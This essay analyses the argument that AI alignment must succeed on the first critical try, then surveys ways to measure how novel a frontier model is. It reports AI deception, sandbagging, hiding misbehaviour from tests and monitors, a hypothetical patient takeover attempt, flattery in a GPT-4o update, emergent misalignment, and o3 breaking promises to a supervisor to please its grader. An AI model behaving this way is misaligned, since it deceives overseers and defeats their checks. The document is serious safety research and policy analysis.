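A long record without failures is weak evidence about a successor that works under different conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think advanced AI is the extreme case of this. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that developers will have to get advanced AI right on the first attempt and will almost certainly fail.

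Yudkowsky had already set out much of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Both works are about alignment, which means making an AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. The argument has four premises:

- Some AI will eventually be able to overpower humanity, and its alignment has to hold from then on.
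- Developers can't safely test alignment under that condition beforehand.
- Engineers who can't test a system under the conditions that matter usually fail at first, unless they understand it extremely well.
- If this attempt fails, nobody will be able to make another.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* says that researchers could solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI with a slightly less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, because current methods seem to offer nothing nearly that safe.

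### Why earlier tests may not count

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides the development of AI into two periods, "Before" and "After". In the first, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. In the second, it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed", according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Boaz Barak's *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

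A misaligned AI that can't win has a good reason to behave well, so its good behaviour doesn't show what it would do if it could win. In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing how a co-worker, Bob, would behave as dictator by letting him pretend to rule a town. Bob may behave perfectly while the townspeople can still beat him up, but a real dictator can order the army to intimidate parliament.

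The AI could be an old design in a situation that nobody had tested, like the guidance software on the first Ariane 5. Developers might try to fool a weaker AI into believing it could take over, but they would need a reliable theory of how it thinks to know whether it had been fooled.

*AGI Ruin* adds that some dangers may appear too late to study. One is deception, where an AI acts as if it were aligned in order to mislead its developers. If deception appears about as early as the average problem, around half of the other problems will first appear in AIs that may already be deceiving people.

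### What the book takes from probes and reactors

Yudkowsky and Soares use space probes to show how hard it is to succeed without a realistic test. Engineers can test a probe on Earth, but they can't fully reproduce the conditions of its flight or bring it back for repair. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that engineers occasionally succeed at the first attempt. They attribute this to strong theories and robust tools, which they think AI research lacks.

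*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, also in the supplement, describes a first attempt that worked. In December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi's team started a reactor of uranium and graphite under the stands of a university sports ground in Chicago. In a chain reaction, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The reaction dies away if each generation of neutrons is smaller than the last, and grows exponentially if each is larger. Fermi let each generation reach 1.0006 times the size of the last, which made the radioactivity double every two minutes. After 28 minutes it had risen about 16,000-fold, and Fermi shut the reactor down.

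If each generation of neutrons in Fermi's pile had been about 1.0065 times as large as the last, the chain reaction would have grown too fast to stop. Below that ratio, its growth depends on a small share of neutrons that appear seconds late, which gives operators time to react. Fermi knew this in advance, but someone who had only watched smaller piles would have had little reason to expect it, since those piles just stayed warm.

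Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a useful level of power can be very close to a disastrous one, and that understanding matters far more than inspectors and rulebooks. *AGI Ruin* similarly compares a powerful AI to a reactor core, which is safe only while its builders' precautions work.

The comparison makes the margin look more fixed than it is. Operators of TRIGA research reactors deliberately exceed the same threshold in short pulses, because the fuel weakens the reaction as it heats up. Good design can therefore make a narrow margin manageable. But the designers could do this only because they understood the physics, so the example also supports the main argument.

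### How often first attempts fail

Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objects that the book describes accidents but never mentions the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned safely. The record partly supports this objection. Organisations attempting a task at Mars that they had never achieved before have succeeded about half the time, excluding launch failures. New rockets from experienced builders have failed on about 30 percent of first flights. These rates don't justify near-certainty of failure. But even a 30 percent chance of killing everyone would be a very strong argument against building the system.

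It is also unclear whether AI developers should count as experienced. They have built many models, but Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment research to alchemy. Aaron Scher, who had read or skimmed nearly every AI safety paper from 2024, agreed in a comment on Buck Shlegeris's *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025). Shlegeris, a safety researcher, had criticised their book for ignoring the best plans for using AI to speed up alignment research. Scher compared such plans to going from alchemy to a successful first Moon landing in about three years, which he considered only "moderately crazy".

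Other writers choose different reference classes and get very different answers. *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* points out that software very rarely works on its first test. But programmers make little effort to avoid errors that do them no harm, so this class probably overstates the risk for a project that people treat as critical. A commenter on Barak's review suggests the more optimistic comparison that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Even this depends on the machine, since a toaster made for America's 120 volts would quickly overheat on Australia's 230.

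*Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* (2025), a forum post, compares alignment to building a bridge. Engineers don't have to build the same bridge 100 times to know it is safe, as long as the plans are good enough. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks first attempts must fail. But most bridges closely resemble earlier ones, and some that went too far beyond their predecessors have collapsed.

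The post also argues that developers can prove limits on a weak AI and carry them over to a stronger one. AlphaGo, for example, became better than any human at the board game Go but never started playing chess. One commenter replied that this doesn't work for an AI meant to be general. Another pointed to probes that failed despite years of work by brilliant engineers, and thought it unreasonable to expect success by default. The post claims only that success is plausible, which doesn't contradict *AGI Ruin*, and it acknowledges that someone might build AGI before anyone has good enough plans.

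The most relevant example is the first atomic bomb. Some physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* (2026) points out that they had ruled out the danger by calculation, contrary to a popular version of the story in which they went ahead without knowing. It adds that Edward Teller, who had raised the possibility, was an author of the report they published in 1946. So people have succeeded at least once on a first attempt with the whole world at stake.

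But the same field also made a serious error in 1954, when the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with about three times the expected force. The book's supplement recounts that the bomb's designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel was inert. Predicting a bomb's exact force required the physicists to know every important reaction. Ruling out that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere was easier, because they only had to show that the air would lose energy faster than it could produce it, even under pessimistic assumptions. A similar worst-case proof for AI alignment would be extremely valuable, but nobody has an equation for the worst an AI might do.

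### The continuity reply

Many critics mainly object to the claim that developers can't test alignment in advance. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano agrees that alignment must work on the first critical try, but he thinks researchers can learn something about it from earlier experiments. *AGI Ruin* also says that weaker systems can provide a lot of information, so the question is how much of it carries over.

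Christiano expects much of what developers learn from weaker AIs to carry over to stronger ones, because developers train AIs continuously as their intelligence gradually increases. No method in use requires a sudden leap from low intelligence to high. Training also rewards impressive work, so it would tend to favor an AI that displayed its abilities over one that hid them. An AI able to do something dangerous should therefore have predecessors that visibly did something slightly less impressive.

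Christiano argues that researchers can study deception in weaker models. If they solve it, they can then study the problems it was hiding. If they don't, deception will be fatal anyway, so the hidden problems barely change the odds. This is a good answer as long as researchers can tell when they have solved deception, which one of Barak's co-authors on a study of AI deception doubted. As models get better at recognising tests, the observed rate of misbehaviour may fall to zero and look like progress.

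Gradual progress doesn't guarantee gradual warnings either. Another commenter on Barak's review imagines an AI whose chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and which will try once it believes the chance is 23 percent. Its developers see nothing wrong for 22 days. If they trick it into overestimating its chances by 5 points, it tries on day 18. They may learn something useful from the attempt, but it has an 18 percent chance of succeeding.

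Barak finds such patience unlikely. The AI would have to care about little except taking over, and hide this perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. It would also exist in many copies, some of which should give themselves away. If each of 1,000 copies had an independent 0.5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that none did would be less than 1 percent. But copies of one model often behave alike, so the chance that they all stay hidden could be much higher.

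Barak therefore expects many failures of increasing size before any that could kill everyone, though he thinks people could ignore them all. Christiano shares part of this worry, because companies can sell useful AI without solving alignment and so may not be forced to solve it in time. *Will there be warning shots?*, also from the book's supplement, is more pessimistic and suggests that AIs may do nothing unmistakably alarming while they are still too weak to be dangerous.

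### One shot or many

In *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier argues that the single-shot claim rests on an unstated assumption that today's AIs are too different from a future superintelligence to teach us anything about it. If progress is continuous, Collier writes, people will have more than one shot.

*Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), by a member of Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, answers that people can have useful experience and still get only one chance. If astronomers discovered an asteroid about to hit the Earth, engineers might have only one chance to deflect it, however much they had learned from earlier spacecraft. In this view, current alignment research is relevant but insufficient. The example supports the point about having one chance, but the book's argument also requires that the experience be insufficient, which the example doesn't show.

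In a reply, Collier conceded that the review had overstated the book's reliance on an AI rapidly improving itself, but not that it had overstated the book's reliance on a sharp break between AIs. Collier also questioned whether there is a fixed level of intelligence at which an AI can take over, because success depends on its opponents, who may have powerful AIs of their own. An AI could exceed human experts at many things and still fail to defeat everyone, which would give people a chance to learn from the attempt.

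Developing advanced AI through a series of models is reassuring only if safety improves faster than the danger grows, because each new model could cause a catastrophe. If each of ten generations had a 5 percent chance of causing one, the total risk would be about 40 percent. If developers learned enough to halve the risk each time, the total would be only about 10 percent.

The time between human-level AI and superintelligence matters for the same reason. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes that developers first build AIs about as capable and trustworthy as the best people, then have them work out how to align more powerful ones. A commenter on *The Problem* estimated that three years with nearly human-level AIs would make a takeover about three times less likely. That figure is a guess, but the idea is reasonable. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, considers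 the book's thesis unproven, partly because the risk depends on what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

### How large the last step would be

In the book's story, an AI called Sable decides to escape while thinking overnight on 200,000 chips. Shlegeris objects that a real company would probably have tried the new technique on gradually larger numbers of chips. A commenter called Vaniver replied that the steps might still be too large. Suppose bad behaviour begins at 40,000 chips and the AI can hide it from 100,000. A company that goes straight from 20,000 chips to 200,000 will never see the behaviour, while one that doubles the number each time will test at 40,000 and 80,000 and so has two chances to catch it.

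A company can be sure of testing inside the visible range only if each step multiplies the number of chips by at most the ratio of the top of that range to the bottom, which is 2.5 here. Nobody knows the ratio for real AIs. If an AI learns to hide bad intentions as soon as it forms them, there is no visible range and even very small steps won't help.

Readers disagree about how new Sable is, even though the book describes its thoughts. Collier sees a radical break because Sable suddenly gains both the desire and the ability to escape. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* thinks that earlier versions probably had similar thoughts but couldn't act on them. The commenter also thinks the technical advances in the story are about as large as those between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.

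A novelty measure could inform this disagreement if it showed whether the last safe AI and the first dangerous one differ only slightly in the respects that affect alignment. That is harder than measuring how much more capable the new AI is. A company could make an existing model dangerous just by giving it control of more computers, and a comparison of the models themselves would show no difference. The model's behaviour could still change greatly, and then even a very long safe record would be weak evidence of safety.

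The most useful evidence would come from AIs that had faced nearly the same choice. One commenter on Barak's review, who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, agrees that progress will be fairly continuous but expects it to be too fast to allow many warnings. If AIs repeatedly tried and failed to seize their company's data centre before any was capable of succeeding, he thinks developers would have several chances to learn how to control AIs of that strength, though perhaps not stronger ones.

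## Candidate measures of novelty for frontier AI models

People who disagree about whether safety evidence carries over from one AI model to the next partly disagree about how different the two models are. There is no standard way to measure that difference, but developers and regulators have written rules for deciding when a new model needs a full safety assessment and when it can rely on its predecessor's. These rules are rough measures of novelty.

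### Five tests for a measure

The engineering record suggests five tests for a useful measure:

- Someone can take it before release. For AI, even that may be too late, because companies often put a new model to work internally first.
- It follows a known pathway from newness to failure, such as new defects or untested conditions.
- Independent raters with the same information give similar scores.
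- Developers can't easily lower the score without also lowering the risk.
- Someone has checked it against outcomes, using models that played no part in designing the measure.

Raters find it hard to agree even when they have a carefully written definition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In April 2026, Anthropic reworded the threshold because readers could take a doubled rate of progress to mean either faster growth in AI's abilities or more productive researchers. Anthropic revised it again in July and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

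Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research, but METR, an independent evaluator, considered it plausible that they had (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR had seen extensive non-public data, so a lack of information probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Both agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

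Companies may game a novelty measure if a high score would cost them money. Boeing had strong financial reasons to present the 737 MAX as a familiar aircraft, and an AI company would have similar reasons if a high novelty score meant months of extra testing.

### Training compute

The simplest candidate is the ratio of a model's training compute to its predecessor's. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give two ways to estimate it:

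- From the hardware, multiply the number of chips, the training time, each chip's top speed and the fraction of that speed the chips reach. For 10,000 chips running for 100 days at 40 percent of 10^15 operations per second, this gives about 3.5 × 10^25 operations.
- From the design, multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of word fragments in the training data, then by 6. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

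Two people with the developer's records should therefore get similar answers, and they can do the calculation before training starts.

Raw compute doesn't reflect improvements in method, so developers also use "effective compute", which multiplies the increase in compute by the gain in efficiency. In Anthropic's example, 3 times the compute and 3 times the efficiency give 9 times the effective compute. Two such increases in a row give 81 times.

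The gain in efficiency is harder to agree on. Analysts estimate it by comparing how much compute the old and new methods need to reach the same result, so the estimate depends on the result they choose. Suppose a new method needs a tenth of the compute to train a model to write software, but just as much as before to teach it history. If raw compute stays the same, effective compute rises tenfold for software and doesn't change for history.

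Neither version of the ratio is closely tied to a pathway to failure. More compute can give a model abilities that its predecessors lacked, but the ratio doesn't show which abilities will appear or when. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its safety argument.

A small amount of compute can also change a model a great deal. A final stage of training that adds 5 percent to the total raises the ratio only from 1 to 1.05, even if it turns a model that answers questions into one that pursues a goal for days. In a legislative proposal, Anthropic (2026) warns that training a dangerous model may take less compute over time, and that lawmakers may then need thresholds based on capability.

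A developer can also avoid a compute threshold by taking smaller steps. If a full assessment is required when a model uses 4 times its predecessor's compute, two successive threefold increases raise compute ninefold without triggering one. Comparing each model with the last one that was fully assessed, instead of the last one released, prevents this.

### Jumps in capability

A jump in capability is more directly related to the danger, because a model can't carry out an attack that is beyond its abilities. Analysts can measure the jump with a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks, or with an index that averages several benchmarks. METR has popularised another measure, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. If that time grows from 4 hours to 16, the jump is two doublings.

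The choice of 50 percent matters because a model may reliably complete only much shorter tasks. Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. A model that completes 8-hour tasks half the time would then succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks shorter than about 5 minutes. A model that improved mainly in reliability could therefore become much more useful for an attack that allows no mistakes, even if its 50 percent score barely changed.

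Capability tests also stop measuring differences between models when the tasks become too easy. If two models both score 99 percent, the test can't show how far apart they are. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased system called Model 2 and said it was less confident in its risk assessment than before. Its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

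Poor testing can also hide a jump in capability. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). A developer that wanted a low score could leave out such techniques on purpose. A model might also deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

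The result also depends on the choice of predecessor. Anthropic says in its technical report on Claude Opus 4.8 that the model beats its direct predecessor, Opus 4.7, on nearly all tests but is weaker overall than Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest earlier model. The strongest earlier model is the better comparison for judging whether anyone has handled such abilities before, while the direct predecessor may be better for judging whether the training introduced new faults.

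A jump in capability has already influenced at least one release decision. Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because of its "large increase in capabilities", and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

### New elements in training and design

An AI version of RAND's count of new steps might include any training method, data source or design feature that no widely used model had relied on, even if it had worked in small experiments. These could cause failure in the familiar way, by introducing new defects. For example, a new way of grading a model's work might accidentally reward the model for hiding mistakes.

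Developers could make this count before training starts, but three problems make it less reliable than it was for plants.

The steps in a plant are separate units in a line, and an engineer can usually tell which one has failed. In AI training, each stage adjusts the same parameters, so a change in one stage can alter what the model learned in another. Counting five new methods as five leaves out the ten possible interactions between pairs of them.

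Raters would also struggle to agree on what to count. Nearly every new model learns from some new data, so a lenient rater might count one new element where a strict rater counts dozens. Outsiders often can't count the new elements at all, because companies keep their methods secret. Anthropic's policy, for example, allows it to remove training details from its public risk reports.

Some new elements are meant to reduce risk. In a report on whether its models might sabotage its work, Anthropic (2025) acknowledges that the training of two earlier models had probably discouraged them from revealing harmful information in their written reasoning. It moved away from this practice in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 so that it could trust their reasoning more. A count of new elements would add one for this change, which is partly fair because even an improvement makes the old models' record less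 relevant.

RAND's best predictor of a plant's output was the share of its heat and mass balances that engineers knew from earlier plants. The closest equivalent for AI may be the share of a model's test results that its developers can predict from earlier models before training it. Outsiders could check sealed predictions without learning how the model was trained, and they could choose which results are predicted so that the developer couldn't pick easy ones.

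That share would probably be low for the most important results. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety buffer, with tests giving warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous ability. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because it couldn't confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques.

### Changes in conditions of use

Another candidate measure compares the planned conditions of use with those in which the predecessor worked, because even an unchanged model can become dangerous in a new setting. The conditions include the tools and accounts the model can use, how long it works without human approval, how many copies run at once, and who gives instructions. The score could be the number of conditions outside the predecessor's range.

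The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also treats these conditions as part of the risk. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists things a risk assessment should consider, including the surrounding system, connected software and the computing power available while the model runs.

Running more copies increases risk in two ways, only one of which is due to novelty. Suppose an agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) does something harmful once in 100,000 tasks. One agent doing 100 tasks a day would do this about once every three years, while 1,000 agents would do it about once a day. The failure rate per task is the same, so the single agent's record still applies. But if the agents also message each other, they will meet situations that no single agent has faced, and the old failure rate may no longer hold. Even 200 agents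 form 19,900 pairs.

The main weakness of this measure is that, before release, a developer knows its own plans but not what its customers will do. Customers may connect new tools or run thousands of copies, and if the developer has published the model's parameters, it may never find out. Someone would therefore have to repeat the measurement after release. A developer could also keep the score low by describing a product as a simple assistant while letting customers use it for much more.

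As with rockets, most changed conditions are also harmless, so testers still have to work out which ones matter.

### Differences in behaviour and internal representations

Once a new model exists, researchers can give it and its predecessor the same tasks and record how often the two act differently. They then don't have to guess what a new training method has done. In principle, they could also use the results to calculate a carry-over weight, since Reznik's formula depends on how far apart two systems' failure rates are.

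The important failures are rare, which makes them hard to detect in testing. Researchers would have to run about 300,000 tasks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a harmful action that occurs once in 100,000. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Anthropic saw warning signs of this in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

A single number can also hide differences in opposite directions. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Claude Opus 4 did better than its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, when neither used extended reasoning. When Opus 4 did use it, it couldn't avoid mentioning the side task, which made it much easier to catch.

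Researchers can also compare internal representations, the patterns of activity inside each model. In one method, they give both models the same 1,000 texts, calculate how similar the activity within each model is for every pair of texts, and measure how closely the two sets of similarities match. A score near 1 means the models organise the texts in nearly the same way.

Such a score is probably harder to fake than answers to test questions, but it is an average. If the new model had learned in training to misbehave only when a particular phrase appeared, and none of the 1,000 texts contained that phrase, the score could still be close to 1. Researchers also need access to both models' internals, which usually only the developer has. Nobody has established how high the score must be to justify relying on the old model's record.

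### European rules

The EU code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It gives lighter treatment to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one whose risks the developer has already assessed and found acceptable. The developer has to meet three conditions for each type of risk:

- It doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
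- The new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no difference in the model's design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk.

A developer that meets these conditions doesn't need independent outside evaluators. A developer can also go without them if it can't find any after reasonable efforts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Meeting the conditions also means a developer doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. In practice, a developer will mostly compare a model with its own earlier models, because it rarely knows enough about a competitor's.

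The provision is sensible because it combines several measures, so a developer can't use a low benchmark score to justify a risky change in tools. Its weakness is that it relies on what the developer knows and foresees. The Ariane 5 team didn't foresee the problem with its guidance software, so it would probably have met all three conditions.

The European Commission's guidelines use compute to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes legally responsible for a new one. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. It expects few current modifications to reach that level, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on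 obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Oddly, this means that for the model with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 for a company that knows the figure but about 0.33 × 10^25 for one that doesn't.

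The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), whatever the developer later does with the same large training run counts as part of the same model's life and "never a new model". The rule is meant to assign responsibility, not to measure danger. As a novelty measure, it would give a score of zero to even a developer's most drastic retraining of an existing model.

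### Company rules

The three leading American developers all began with triggers based on effective compute and have since replaced them.

| Company | Superseded trigger for new tests | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 times the effective compute, or three months (2023), then six months (2024), of other improvements | A public model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed, or an internal model with significantly greater risks (2026) |
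| OpenAI | More than 2 times the effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | Any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 6 times the effective compute, or three months of further training (2024) | A new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance (2025) |

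The old multiples ranged from 2 to 6, which suggests the companies had no shared evidence about how large a step was safe. The newer rules can cover dangers that a compute threshold would miss, but they depend on words such as "significantly" and "material", so an outsider can't easily tell when a company has broken them.

Anthropic's current rule is in version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026 and was still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). When the company decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It also publishes a report on all its main models every three to six months, whether or not anything has changed. A fixed schedule is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that a model is new. But Anthropic lengthened its earlier testing schedule from three months to six because the shorter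 one led teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report was mainly about Claude Opus 4. The company judged that the report also covered Opus 4.1, but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. The conclusion about Opus 4 rested partly on its similarity to earlier models. Anthropic wrote that it would have been somewhat more worried about sandbagging if it had never deployed models with broadly similar designs, training and scale. This amounts to an informal carry-over weight, although the company didn't put a number on it.

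OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to measuring conditions of use. It covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as releasing its parameters, if those changes mean the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. In May 2026 the company published a separate document on its legal obligations, but said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind's rule in the table comes from version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) dates to September 2025.

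Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a different kind of rule, a legal "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI, as one of five principles for legislation (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while the proposed law would require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The wait gives developers time to find a model's faults before those faults can affect its successor. But the law would have to define "new frontier model", or a company could avoid the wait by calling each one an update.

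### A worked example

Suppose a company has a model that works alone and completes 4-hour tasks half the time. The company is considering two successors. Model A uses four times the compute with the old training recipe. Model B uses the same compute as the old model but adds a new training method and works in teams of 50 agents. The figures for effective compute, task length and behaviour in the table are invented.

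| Measure | Model A | Model B | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute compared with the old model | 4 times | 1 time | A |
| Effective compute compared with the old model | 4 times | 1 to 8 times, depending on the task | Unclear |
| Length of task completed half the time, one copy | 8 hours | 6 hours | A |
| Length of task completed half the time, as actually used | 8 hours | 20 hours | B |
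| New elements in training | 0 | 1 | B |
| New conditions of use | 0 | 2 | B |
| Tasks on which behaviour differs, one copy | 6% | 5% | A |
| Tasks on which behaviour differs, as actually used | 6% | 20% | B |

Two conditions are new for Model B. Many copies run at once, and they take instructions from each other as well as from people.

A is more novel than B by raw compute, but less novel by the counts of new elements and conditions. For capability and behaviour, the ranking depends on whether testers run one copy of B or a team of copies. A company that tests single copies, which is cheaper and simpler, would conclude that B is the smaller step.

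The rules would also treat the two models differently. Anthropic's old fourfold trigger would have required a full assessment of A. It would have covered B only if testers measured effective compute on a task where the new method helped a lot, or once six months of improvements had built up. Google DeepMind's old sixfold trigger would not have applied to A. Under the EU code, neither model would count as similarly safe if its higher scores materially raised the risk. If B's single-copy scores had not risen, its treatment would depend on whether the developer recognised that teamwork or the new training method could raise the risk.

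Either model could be the more dangerous one. A could suddenly gain an ability that no smaller model had, and B could fail in ways that no single agent has. The company could try to compare them by combining the measures into one score, for example by counting one point for each doubling of compute and w points for each new element or condition. A would then score 2 and B would score 3w, so B would be more novel if w was more than about 0.67. RAND could estimate weights like this because it knew how well 43 plants had worked. For AI, the company would have to estimate w from how successive models have behaved.

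## What the record of successive AI models shows

Nobody seems to have published a study that scores how new each model in a set was and compares those scores with what went wrong after release. Such a study would supply these weights. A company may have done one privately.

The nearest published work concerns individual answers, since an update can raise a model's average accuracy and still break some previously correct answers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested signals for predicting these failures on six benchmarks, covering five updates within model families and the larger change from Llama 2 to Llama 3. One group of signals compared the probabilities that the old and new models gave to an answer, which measures novelty on a very small scale. These signals worked best for harder mathematics and programming, while the new model's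 own confidence was a better predictor for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. No signal was best in every case, and combining them rarely helped.

The same update can also cause more regressions in one use than in another. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document answers a search query. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5, the rate of lost abilities was 4.8 percent with a simple prompt and 11.5 percent with a detailed marking scheme. Any score for the distance between the two models would be the same in both cases.

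Over longer periods, newer models do better, as newer airliners do. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which searches for questions that expose a model's weaknesses, reports that the average error rate fell from 75 percent for GPT-3.5 to 29 percent for GPT-5.2. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) counts 68 percent fewer user-reported problems for Llama 3 than for Llama 2, although such counts also depend on how many people use a model. A study of novelty would have to separate this general improvement from the effect of any single change from one model to the next.

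### Small changes with large effects

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several improvements, including better use of customers' feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

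Training compute would almost certainly have given little warning about this GPT-4o update, and its benchmark scores looked good. The update had at least three new elements, but counting them might not have set it apart, because OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year and such updates often combined many small adjustments.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company had no release test for flattery, and it released the update because a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Afterwards it concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". If all updates were equally risky, novelty would not help predict which ones fail. But one incident can't support so broad a conclusion, and OpenAI's account doesn't compare this update with the ones that caused no trouble.

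Experiments show more clearly that a small change to a model can alter its behaviour in unrelated areas. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 examples of answers containing code with undisclosed security holes. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When the researchers changed the training requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, this broad misbehaviour almost disappeared.

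The two fine-tuned models were trained on the same code with about the same amount of compute, so they would count as equally new by either compute or the number of new elements. Only one was dangerous, because of what its training examples implied about the assistant's intentions, which neither measure takes into account.

Later researchers found similar effects when they rewarded a model for cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a small open model, Olmo-7b, began to misbehave more broadly after such training. These experimenters were trying to produce harmful behavior, so their results show what a small change can do but can't be used to estimate how often ordinary updates have the same effect.

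### More of the same training

A model can also change even when its developer adds nothing new. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether more of this training makes a model favour what the grader rewards over what its users or developers want.

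The difficulty is that the two usually agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore made them disagree:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts saying that the grader rewards one habit, such as using single quotation marks in code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
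3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, which didn't mention the preferences.
4. They measured how far the copies' habits differed, and whether the difference followed the grader or the leadership.

They did this with four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run without safety training, and made 36 fine-tuned copies of each. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. The results changed much less between versions when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to graders in particular.

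Another experiment involved honesty instead of punctuation. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

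If testers had seen only the last version in the honest condition, they would have thought it the more trustworthy of the two.

The increase was smaller and sometimes uncertain on two of the four main sets of programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The o3 result may depend on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI used, or on the tasks it chose.

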